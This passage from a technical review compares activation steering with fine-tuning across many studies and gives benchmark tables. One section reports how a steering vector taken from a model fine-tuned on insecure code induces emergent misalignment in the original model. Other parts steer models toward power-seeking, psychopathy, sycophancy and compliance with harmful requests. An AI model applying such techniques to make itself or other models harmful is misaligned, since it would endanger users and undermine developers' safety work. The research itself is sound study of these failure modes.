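They then compared places to steer by the highest average trait score each could reach with a coherence of at least 80 out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the residual stream scored 17.8 after the MLP and 29.6 after attention, while steering the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons, but did worse at making Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. For hallucination, it scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the stream after attention.

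The advantage over steering the residual stream just after the same attention layer must come from a better vector, not from the location alone. The model multiplies each head's output by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream, so adding a fixed vector to three heads is the same as adding a different fixed vector to the stream at that point. The vector is probably better because it leaves out what the other heads and the earlier layers added to the average. Xenos and colleagues used a filter to address this contamination problem.

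The search may be harder in other models, because Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of both Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

### Repetition over long conversations

Most of these tests look at single answers, although a chatbot has to stay coherent over many turns. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide a mistake or to dismiss a distressed user. They then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. The steering direction came from a trained linear classifier, and they compared three rules for applying it:

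- add the same push to every token
- move each token on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary to a fixed target on the right side
- reflect each token on the wrong side across the boundary

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target at 4. The target rule moves tokens at −3 and −0.2 both to 4. Reflection moves them to 3 and 0.2, so a token just on the wrong side of the boundary barely changes. Both rules leave tokens above 0 unchanged, whereas the reflection in K-Steering changes those too.

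All three rules restored most of the lost honesty and compassion. The constant push lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, even at the settings chosen to preserve coherence. Reflection preserved ability best. The target rule did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, ordinary text lay near or below the boundary, so the rule moved many harmless tokens a long way.

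Herbster and colleagues then ran conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. They counted repeated four-word sequences and sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn. Repetition builds up in any conversation, but it was highest with the constant push and lowest with reflection. Coherence also declined over the ten turns about compassion with the constant push, but not with the other two rules. A constant push that works well on single answers can therefore still be unsuitable for a chatbot.

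### Misbehaviour copied from a fine-tuned model

A steering vector can also transfer misbehaviour from the model that supplied its activations. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and steered the original model with the difference.

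Researchers measured the share of answers that were harmful and reasonably coherent (above 50 on the coherence scale) on two sets of harmful requests. The share was close to zero for the original model. Steering with one vector raised it in all 16 request categories, and steering with vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice also raised it.

Overall, the steered model gave more such answers than the fine-tuned one, although the fine-tuned model gave more in some categories. Cao and colleagues used a steering strength of 3, three times the average shift that fine-tuning had caused, so this result doesn't show that steering is inherently more dangerous. The misbehaviour also came from fine-tuning originally. An ordinary CAA vector comes from comparing two kinds of text in one model, so it wouldn't capture this difference between models.

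### Fine-tuning on the same tests

Fine-tuning has many of the same side effects. Siu and colleagues cite evidence that SFT on data unrelated to safety can make a model more toxic, less fair and less safe, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can increase sycophancy and political bias and reduce truthfulness. Yang and colleagues put steering and fine-tuning through the same tests, which a fair comparison requires. These are their results for English prompts, with all three measures on scales from 0 to 2.

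| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
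| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Difference in means did more damage relative to its effect than LoRA did, especially in the smaller model, where it reduced fluency about nine times as much as LoRA and achieved less than a third of the gain. But A-PSR did no more damage than LoRA in the larger model and had a much stronger effect. SFT made answers less relevant than any other method in the table, although Yang and colleagues tested it on only 13 concepts in the smaller model and 15 in the larger, compared with 50 for the other methods.

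Luo and colleagues found that changing the weights has side effects too. LoRA lowered the score on school mathematics from 75.2% to 29.0%, while CAA lowered it to 14.0% and SKOP only to 66.6%. LoRA did more damage as they trained it on more examples, so the amount of training matters in much the same way as the steering strength.

Neither study tested sycophancy, moral judgement or political views, where Siu and colleagues found some of steering's largest side effects. Siu and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models.

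## The view that steering can match fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the weights affect the output only through the activations they produce. If a fine-tuned model answers differently, its activations must differ from the original model's, and steering could in principle add that difference directly. How much of the difference a steering method can add depends on how much the change it makes can vary from one activation to another.

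### What a weight change adds to an activation

Much of a language model consists of linear steps. Each one multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W and may add a bias b:

output = Wh + b

A layer with weights W and bias b turns its input h into Wh + b. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output moves by ΔW·h, which depends on h. If it changes b by Δb, the output moves by Δb whatever h is. Steering adds αv to the output whatever h is, so it is exactly the same as changing the bias by αv.

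The simplest weight change has rank one. It combines two vectors, u and a, into the matrix uaᵀ, and its effect on an activation is

(uaᵀ)h = (a·h)u

This is a steering vector u whose strength a·h depends on the input. For example, if u = (3,0), the steering vector from the first toy example, and a = (0,1), then the activation's second number sets the strength.

| Activation | Steering vector adds | Rank-one weight change adds |
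|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (3,0) | (6,0) |
| (1,1) | (3,0) | (3,0) |
| (1,0) | (3,0) | (0,0) |
| (1,−1) | (3,0) | (−3,0) |

LoRA at rank 8 adds eight such pushes to a linear step, each with its own direction and its own rule for the strength.

A constant vector can still copy the average effect of a weight change. The four pushes in the last column average (1.5,0), so a steering vector of (1.5,0) would be right on average and wrong by 4.5 in the worst cases. Cao and colleagues used an average of this kind to transfer misbehaviour from a fine-tuned model. Steering should therefore come closest to fine-tuning when every input needs roughly the same push. This may be true of a more cheerful tone, but probably not of arithmetic, where the right change depends on the numbers in the question.

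### Copying fine-tuning to a first approximation

Adila and colleagues extend this algebra to the MLP, which has a nonlinear function φ between two linear steps: y = W₂φ(W₁h). Write m for φ(W₁h), the numbers in the middle. If fine-tuning changes both matrices slightly, the output moves by about

ΔW₂·m + W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ (ΔW₁·h)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Adding Δh to the MLP's input instead moves the output by about

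W₂[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ (W₁Δh)]

The second expression matches the last part of the first if W₁Δh = ΔW₁·h. If W₁ and h are single numbers, raising W₁ from 1 to 1.1 has the same effect at h = 3 as adding 0.3 to h. At h = 5 the same change in W₁ is equivalent to adding 0.5, so a constant vector can't match it at both values of h.

Steering the MLP's input can't in general reproduce the other part, ΔW₂·m. If W₂ writes only along one direction, no input can move the MLP's output along another, but a change to W₂ can. Steering after the MLP removes this restriction. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use an MLP with two input matrices instead of one. The derivation for them has the same structure, but a single Δh has to replace the changes to both matrices.

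The equivalence is "first-order", meaning that it ignores terms that grow with the square of the change. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence may not hold for large changes, so it doesn't establish that steering can copy heavy fine-tuning.

They steer one step later in the layer, after the whole block, when the attention and MLP outputs have both joined the residual stream. In a Llama model answering common-sense questions, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's full output. Steering later has an advantage because the adapter can read the whole stream. Adding a given vector to the MLP's output or to the stream straight afterwards produces the same sum, but an adapter that reads only the MLP's output can't respond to anything else in the stream. If the MLP's output were zero for every input, that adapter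 could add only a constant.

Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025), a post by the same research group, compares steering locations using "oracle" steering, which adds the exact difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. The block output was the most expressive location. Oracle steering isn't useful in practice, because anyone who has the fine-tuned model can just run it, but it reduces the problem to finding how simple a function of the activation can be and still approximate that difference.

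### How close trained adapters come

The function they chose is a trained adapter, a pair of thin matrices at every layer, here usually with nothing nonlinear between them. Gradient descent fits these adapters to the same examples that SFT uses, without contrast pairs. By the algebra above, a rank-8 linear adapter is a rank-8 weight change applied to the residual stream.

The tests covered yes/no questions, common sense, science, two sets of maths problems, and ListOps (nested operations on lists). The table shows each method's average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

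| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Adapters after each block, rank 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Single trained vectors | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

Adila and colleagues summarise the adapters' gap as 0.2% to 0.9%, with 0.04% of the model's parameters trained. Their ICML abstract gives a slightly wider gap, 0.4% to 1.5%. They also describe the adapters as consistently better than LoRA. That isn't true for Qwen 3 4B, although LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters there.

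ReFT (representation fine-tuning) is the earlier method closest to the new adapters. Its standard form makes the same edit as MSRS but without the mask, moving an activation's coordinates along a few perpendicular directions to trained targets. Users normally search for the best layers to edit, but in this comparison ReFT edited every layer, as the new adapters did. Both methods read from and write to the residual stream, so much of the new adapters' lead may come from not requiring the directions to be perpendicular.

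Matching full fine-tuning means less where full fine-tuning did badly. On Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense, fully fine-tuned Gemma scored 51.4%, close to guessing, so the adapters' 50.8% doesn't show that they can learn the task. On the same test, Llama 3.2 1B scored 58.2% with full fine-tuning and 64.3% with LoRA at rank 16, so full fine-tuning doesn't always give the highest score.

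The last row of the table is closer to ordinary steering. As in CAA, each vector is added unchanged to every activation, but these vectors are learned by gradient descent. In Llama 3.1 8B, they came within 1.7 points of full fine-tuning on average, using about 0.001% of the parameters. They were much weaker on some tasks, such as ListOps in Qwen, where they fell 11.8 points short, compared with 3.1 for the rank-8 adapters. Most of fine-tuning's benefit on these tests evidently doesn't require a change to the activations that varies with the input, but some of it does.

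Training for open-ended answers gave similar results. After training on about 52,000 instructions, Llama 3.1 8B won 11.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when all its weights were trained, 11.0% to 11.3% with the adapters, and 10.5% with LoRA at rank 8. The standard errors are about half a percentage point, so these differences could be noise. With reinforcement learning on school maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 84.7% with the adapters and 81.5% with LoRA.

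These experiments all test whether adapters can learn tasks, and none steers a trait such as honesty or warmth. Learning a task is arguably harder than steering a trait, but the results don't show whether adapters would change a model's character as thoroughly as fine-tuning does. Adila and colleagues also did not study side effects in detail.

### One training method in three places

A fairer way to compare steering with fine-tuning is to train both on the same data with the same loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, did this with a steering vector, LoRA and direct changes to some of the MLP's weights. They treat all three as cases of one formula:

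output = (W + α₁ΔW)h + (b + α₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias, LoRA changes only the weights, and direct fine-tuning changes both. An engineer can adjust the strength of each change after training.

To see what steering strength does, they take pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities measures preference for the trait, and their total measures utility, the model's ability to give a sensible answer. If steering moves the probabilities from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.15 and 0.05, preference swings from 1:3 against the trait to 3:1 in favour, but the total falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The total can be misleading, because it also falls if the model switches to a third answer that is just as good.

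All three kinds of change produced similar curves. As the strength rose from zero, the logarithm of the preference ratio rose in nearly a straight line, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero and declined on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model's activations normally stay near a limited region, which they call a manifold, and that later layers handle activations badly outside it. They write

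log preference ratio = (kα + c) · D(α) + d

where k measures how well the change lines up with the trait, c and d are constants, and D(α) shrinks as the activation leaves the region. A small push raises kα while D stays near 1. A large push lowers D faster than it raises kα, which would explain why Bas and Novak saw trait scores peak and then fall.

The formula fits the measured curves well, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings (1 is a perfect fit). But it has up to nine adjustable numbers for each curve, and the curves are smooth, so other explanations could probably fit just as well. The similarity between the steering and fine-tuning curves is more persuasive, and suggests that too much steering and too much fine-tuning damage a model in the same way.

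The next table compares the methods on two tests. In one, a language model scored the text for power-seeking from 0 to 4. The other covers ten AxBench concepts, and its score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency.

| Method | Power-seeking, Gemma 2 9B | Power-seeking, Qwen 2.5 7B | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | AxBench, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
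| No change | 1.87 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference in means | 2.95 | 3.17 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Vector trained with the SFT loss | 3.30 | 3.58 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| LoRA trained with the SFT loss | 3.41 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| MLP weights trained with the SFT loss | 3.50 | 3.53 | 1.45 | 1.13 |

The trained vector is about level with LoRA in Gemma and ahead of it in Qwen. Difference in means has the same form as the trained vector, but it scored about a third lower on AxBench. On a third test, which asked the models to choose answers typical of psychopathy, difference in means barely moved the models from 50% (53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen), while the trained vector reached 97% in both. The gap between CAA and fine-tuning in these tests therefore comes mostly from how the vector is found, and editing activations instead of weights lowers scores only a little by itself.

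Xu and colleagues also designed a loss, SPLIT, that keeps both answers in a pair probable but requires the preferred one to be more probable by a margin. With this loss, the vector scored 1.65 on AxBench in both models and LoRA scored 1.64. The comparison probably understates what fine-tuning can do, because they intervened at only one layer of each model, whereas engineers usually apply LoRA to many layers.

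### MAT-STEER against SFT and DPO

Nguyen and colleagues, who developed MAT-STEER, made the best-known claim that steering beats fine-tuning. They trained every method on the same three datasets together, using LoRA for SFT and DPO, and measured multiple-choice accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
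| ITI | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 |
| SFT | 54.02 | 55.51 | 57.29 |
| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| MAT-STEER | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

MAT-STEER, which trains its steering vectors and gates, scores 5.8 points higher than DPO on truthfulness and 1.7 and 2.8 points higher on the other two tests. ITI, a simpler steering method from Li and colleagues, lacks this training and scores lower than both SFT and DPO on every test.

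ITI did better in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it beat SFT on truthfulness (58.09 against 56.52) and narrowly on toxicity (58.15 against 57.76). It also beat DPO on toxicity. Simple steering can therefore beat fine-tuning on some tests, but its results depend more on the model. MAT-STEER came first on all three tests in Qwen as well.

The fine-tuned models may not have trained for long enough. Nguyen and colleagues ran LoRA for 10 iterations with 16 examples in each batch and a learning rate of 0.000005. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, used 0.001 for LoRA at rank 8, 200 times as high. If an "iteration" is one batch, Nguyen and colleagues' LoRA models trained on only 160 examples. If it is a full pass through the data, they trained for longer, but each step was still very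 small. Steering's lead of 2 or 3 points over SFT or DPO might disappear with better fine-tuning settings.

The same doubt applies to the result on data efficiency. With 10% of the training data, MAT-STEER scored 60.05 on TruthfulQA, higher than SFT and DPO scored with all of it. Only 40% of TruthfulQA's questions were used for training, so 10% of those would be about 33 questions. That score is impressive regardless of how the baselines performed, but if SFT and DPO were undertrained, they would have gained little from the other 90% of the data.

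Nguyen and colleagues tested open-ended answers on HelpSteer, with GPT-4o rating each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-STEER's answer had the higher average rating in 59.75% of comparisons with SFT and 62.88% of those with DPO. Higher ratings for complexity and verbosity raise the average, so an answer can win partly by being longer.

Adding a fourth dataset, of science questions, gave a more balanced comparison. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did slightly better than MAT-STEER on the new questions, at 77.92% against 77.46%, but its average on the original three tests fell by 2.74 points, far more than MAT-STEER's.

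### Eleven tasks and ten examples

Hsu and colleagues tested a simpler learned method, CLAS, on tasks for which examples are scarce. It changes each activation to

h' = h + (c·h + c₀)d

The engineer fixes the output direction d in advance. Training adjusts only c and c₀, which set the strength, using the same next-token loss as SFT. This is a rank-one weight change plus a bias change. The gate has the same form as the one Gurgurov and colleagues use.

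For each task, they found the direction d at every layer from up to 200 prompts, labelled for whether the concept was present. They then trained the strengths on 10 example answers, and trained LoRA and ReFT, both at rank one, on the same 10. A fourth method, fixed steering, used the same directions as CLAS with a single strength chosen by trial. The prompts never stated the task. The scores below are percentages averaged over four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each tested on 50 prompts per task.

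| Task | Fixed steering | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 88 | 91 | 84 | 83 |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 82 | 77 | 37 | 52 |
| Step-by-step maths | 42 | 76 | 77 | 79 |
| Positive sentiment | 86 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
| Code in C++ | 57 | 63 | 63 | 61 |
| Academic questions | 59 | 80 | 83 | 71 |
| Translation | 43 | 65 | 87 | 88 |
| Avoiding repetition | 59 | 94 | 97 | 98 |
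| Personal summary | 56 | 65 | 46 | 30 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 62 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

Excluding the last task, CLAS averages 79.1, LoRA 75.5 and ReFT 75.1. CLAS leads because of two tasks, complex vocabulary and personal summaries. On the other eight, LoRA averages 84.1 and CLAS 81.2. Fixed steering is competitive on style and refusal tasks but falls far behind on maths, translation and avoiding repetition, roughly as we would expect from the algebra.

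The near-zero scores on the last task mostly reflect broken models. After training on that task's 10 answers, the LoRA and ReFT models lost between 31 and 67 points on average across all eleven tasks, while CLAS lost between 1 and 19.

An experiment with random directions helps to explain CLAS's advantage. When Hsu and colleagues replaced d with a random vector at each layer, fixed steering mostly failed, averaging 29%. CLAS still averaged 62%, nearly as much as fixed steering with a good direction (66%). It did the maths, translation and coding tasks about as well as before, so its performance on those tasks comes mostly from training the strengths. It failed at complex vocabulary, personal summaries and following instructions. Apart from harmful compliance, these were the only tasks on which ordinary CLAS clearly beat LoRA and ReFT. The good direction matters for these three tasks, and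 it came from labelled prompts that the fine-tuning methods never saw. Hsu and colleagues point out that such labels are much cheaper than written answers, which is a fair practical argument for CLAS, but the comparison doesn't give every method the same information.

The lead also depends on having only 10 example answers. These are averages over all eleven tasks and four models.

| Example answers | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
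|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

When trained on 100 answers, LoRA overtakes steering. Oddly, it then gets worse with 450, possibly because settings that suited a tiny dataset didn't suit a larger one.

Limiting LoRA and ReFT to rank one wasn't their main handicap when data were scarce. With 10 answers, raising LoRA to rank 4 lifted its ten-task average only from 75.5 to 77.5, and rank 8 gave no gain. ReFT got worse at higher ranks. A higher rank could help more with 450 answers, but Hsu and colleagues report results for higher ranks only on the smallest dataset. They also applied LoRA to just one matrix per layer.

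### Reversing, adjusting and recombining

Even if steering only matches fine-tuning, it might be the better choice for practical reasons. An engineer can switch steering off to get the original model back, change its strength between answers, and combine traits without training a new model for every mixture, none of which full fine-tuning directly allows.

LoRA has some of the flexibility usually credited to steering. Its matrices can stay separate from the model's own weights, so removing them restores the original model. Its strength is also adjustable, and Xu and colleagues found that changing it has much the same effect as changing the strength of a steering vector. LoRA adapters trained for different traits can also be merged. When Nguyen and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B, the merged adapters scored 53.26 on truthfulness, 54.65 on toxicity and 55.38 on bias, between 0.8 and 1.9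 points below a single adapter trained with SFT on all three.

A direction built from labelled prompts can also detect the trait, so an engineer who builds one for steering gets a monitor with no extra work. A simple classifier using the directions in CLAS identified the concept in 95% of new prompts, averaged over layers and models, compared with 72% for LoRA's directions, 70% for ReFT's and 67% for random ones. The CLAS directions had an advantage in this comparison because they came from a method that fits exactly this kind of label.

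CLAS can also vary the steering strength within one answer. Hsu and colleagues asked for a JSON object with two edited versions of a text and one exact copy, and steered the first version towards negative sentiment and the second towards positive. A fixed strength couldn't do both, because its sign sets the sentiment of the whole answer. CLAS did both in all four models and left the copy almost unchanged. The researchers didn't test LoRA on this task, although its effect also varies with the activation.

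Plain vectors are the easiest to recombine, but they do worst compared with fine-tuning. MAT-STEER needs retraining for each new trait. Hsu and colleagues trained and tested CLAS on each of the eleven tasks separately. The gates used by Gurgurov and colleagues did much worse on pairs of traits when trained separately than when trained together, so the gates in CLAS may not combine freely either.

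## The view that training changes behaviour further than steering

Those who think training changes behaviour further than steering argue that a fixed steering vector can only strengthen what a model already represents, while training can add new behaviour, which the model then carries into situations its training data never covered. They generalise from cases such as teaching a model a language. A model that has read a lot of French has directions in its activations associated with French, and a steering vector can push along them until the model answers in French. This wouldn't work for a newly invented language the model has never seen, because it has no such direction to strengthen. Fine-tuning on enough examples could still teach the model that language, because training changes how every layer responds to every word.

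MAT-STEER's better results than SFT and DPO don't refute this view, because its gates vary how strongly it steers and the fine-tuned models it was compared with may have had too little training. If the view is right, steering should work as well as training for behaviour the model already has, but less well for behaviour it lacks. Trained behaviour should also be more reliable on unfamiliar prompts.

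### Five hundred concepts

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because earlier tests of steering covered only a few methods at a small scale. The model has to answer a general instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and gave each method up to 144 example answers per concept, half of which contained the concept. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that leaves out the concept scores zero even if it is relevant and fluent.

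| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| SFT | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
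| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Vector trained with the SFT loss | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Difference in means scored only 27% to 53% as much as LoRA, depending on the model and layer, even though the way settings were chosen favoured steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and used the best one on five others. The fine-tuned models had no strength to adjust, and they learned only from the examples that contained the concept. SFT's score is the least certain because Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts.

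Prompting had the highest average score on AxBench, so the models could already write about the concepts when asked. The benchmark mostly tests whether a method can bring out something the model already knows. Plain steering vectors did badly at this, which suggests that steering is weak at more than teaching a model new things.

The vectors steered badly even though they captured the concept. Wu and colleagues also used them as detectors, and difference in means ranked a text with the concept above a text without it about 94% of the time. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but steered even worse.

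The fixed form of the vector isn't the whole explanation either. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more probable. During generation, the method adds this direction in the same way as a difference-in-means vector. It matched LoRA at layer 10 of the smaller model and did slightly better at layer 20 of the larger one, but did much worse at the other two layers. So at a suitable layer, one constant vector can do about as well as LoRA on this task, provided that it is learned by gradient descent.

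The last row seems to contradict this, since that vector was also trained by gradient descent and scored almost nothing. The low score may be due to the strength at which the vector was applied. Training fits the vector to be added as it is, but at test time Wu and colleagues multiplied it, like the other vectors, by a strength based on how strongly it responds to text. Xu and colleagues later trained a vector of the same form and found that it did about as well as LoRA in Gemma 2 9B. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those in AxBench, because they used ten concepts on which even the unsteered model scored 0.50, but they suggest that the AxBench row doesn't show the limit of what such vectors can do.

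### Choosing better autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference in means, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels are partly responsible. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features but doesn't label them. AxBench took its labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue in which a language model describes each feature, often in terms of particular words rather than broader ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature can't produce the labelled concept.

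Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with ones based on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. A feature that is active throughout posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere gets the label "baseball". They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. In Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA models in AxBench, although prompting did better.

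However, Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the new concepts. They compared their features with the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for the old ones. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because a topic such as baseball is easier to write about than many of the old concepts, and LoRA probably would have too. As evidence that the features themselves got better, Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between features and prompting on the concept rating alone had mostly closed.

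The selection also favours the autoencoder. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, so the concepts they tested depended on the autoencoder, whereas an engineer usually starts with a concept and needs a vector for it. They say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The reply shows that bad labels made sparse autoencoders perform worse, but not that sparse autoencoders match LoRA on the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which they say makes steering less useful in products.

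### A direction made from two fine-tuned models

AxBench compares methods on instructions of a familiar kind, so it says little about whether training carries over to new situations. Fierro and Roger (2025) looked at this more directly in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune one copy of a model towards a trait and another copy towards its opposite, then subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of weights, and they add it to the original model:

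W' = W + k(W₊ − W₋)

This is the weight version of a difference in means. Both copies also learn things unrelated to the trait, such as the length and format of the training answers, and the subtraction cancels whatever they learn in common. Suppose one weight starts at 5, training towards the trait adds 2 and training away from it subtracts 2, while the format of the answers adds 1 in both cases. The copies end at 8 and 4, and their difference of 4 contains only the effect of the trait. As with a steering vector, an engineer can adjust the strength k or reverse its sign. Unlike with a steering vector, the resulting change to an activation h is k(W₊ − W₋)h, which depends on h.

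Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy and to make models misaligned on purpose. On prompts unlike the training data, it often changed behaviour further than activation steering did before the model's general abilities declined. This fits the claim that training changes behaviour further than steering, and both methods use a similar contrast between a trait and its opposite. However, Fierro and Roger acknowledge that they tried only one method of activation steering. In AxBench, a trained vector scored about twice as high as a difference in means, so a better vector might have closed some of the gap.

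### What reinforcement learning adds to image and video models

The clearest evidence that bringing out old abilities differs from teaching new ones comes from models that make images and videos. These models start from random noise and repeatedly predict how to change it until a picture appears. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards pictures that people would prefer or that show the requested words spelled correctly. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this improvement fixed vectors could reproduce.

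Meral and colleagues took eight models that others had already trained in this way, froze the original version of each and added a vector after every block. The vectors are the same for every prompt and every part of the picture, and differ only by layer and by stage of the drawing process. They fitted the vectors by gradient descent to bring the steered model's predictions as close as possible to those of the trained model. They compared the result with a training-free version, which adds the average difference between the two models' activations, and with a LoRA of the same size. The table shows the percentage of the original training's gain that each method recovered.

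| What the original training improved | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors | Same-size LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, images | 61.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Legible text, images | 21.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| Correct objects and layout, images | 12.2 | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Human preference, videos | 59.3 | 111.9 | 69.7 |
| Visual reasoning, videos | 60.8 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| Likeness of six new people, images | – | 68 to 83 | 81 to 91 |
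| Likeness of four new subjects, images | – | 73 to 95 | 94 to 100 |

In the first five rows, which come from reinforcement learning, the LoRA has no clear advantage, even though its change to an activation can vary with the prompt. Recovery can exceed 100% because the fitting copies the trained model's predictions without using the reward, so an imperfect copy can happen to score higher than the trained model.

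One fixed vector can make a model spell whatever words a prompt asks for, because the frozen model combines the vector with different words each time. Meral and colleagues traced the effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the image models, and found that the vectors work mainly by changing what information from the prompt reaches the picture through attention. When attention used the prompt's unsteered representation instead, only 20.5% of the gain in legible text remained. The algebra of fixed vectors leaves this out, since it gives the change at the point of steering but not what later layers do with it.

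Meral and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute. In one check, they chose prompts on which the original model had failed three times to draw the right objects in the right arrangement. It succeeded on a fourth attempt 14.9% of the time, so it evidently had the ability but was unreliable. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 64 percentage points, and steering vectors achieved almost all of that increase.

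In the last two rows, however, the LoRA recovered more than the vectors. These models had learned a new subject through supervised fine-tuning on a few pictures. For the six people, whom Meral and colleagues invented so that no model could have seen them, the vectors produced someone who looked roughly right but was recognisably a different person. For a toy cat, the vectors missed details of its painted face.

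This fits the claim about training, but the subjects were new and the method was supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues did not use supervised fine-tuning to strengthen an existing skill, or reinforcement learning to teach a new face, so either difference could explain the gap. Under the strict version of the claim, vectors can only strengthen what the model already represents. The vectors recovered over two thirds of the likeness of a new face, which is surprising under that version unless much of a new face is a combination of familiar features such as age, hair and build.

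The averaged vectors recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain across all eight models trained by reinforcement learning. For legible text, averaging entirely missed the directions that held most of the gain. An engineer who tried only averaging would have concluded that this skill requires changing the weights.

### Whether language models show the same split

Some work on language models supports the same conclusion as the first five rows. Meral and colleagues cite experiments by Sinii and colleagues in which steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to maths problems, matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

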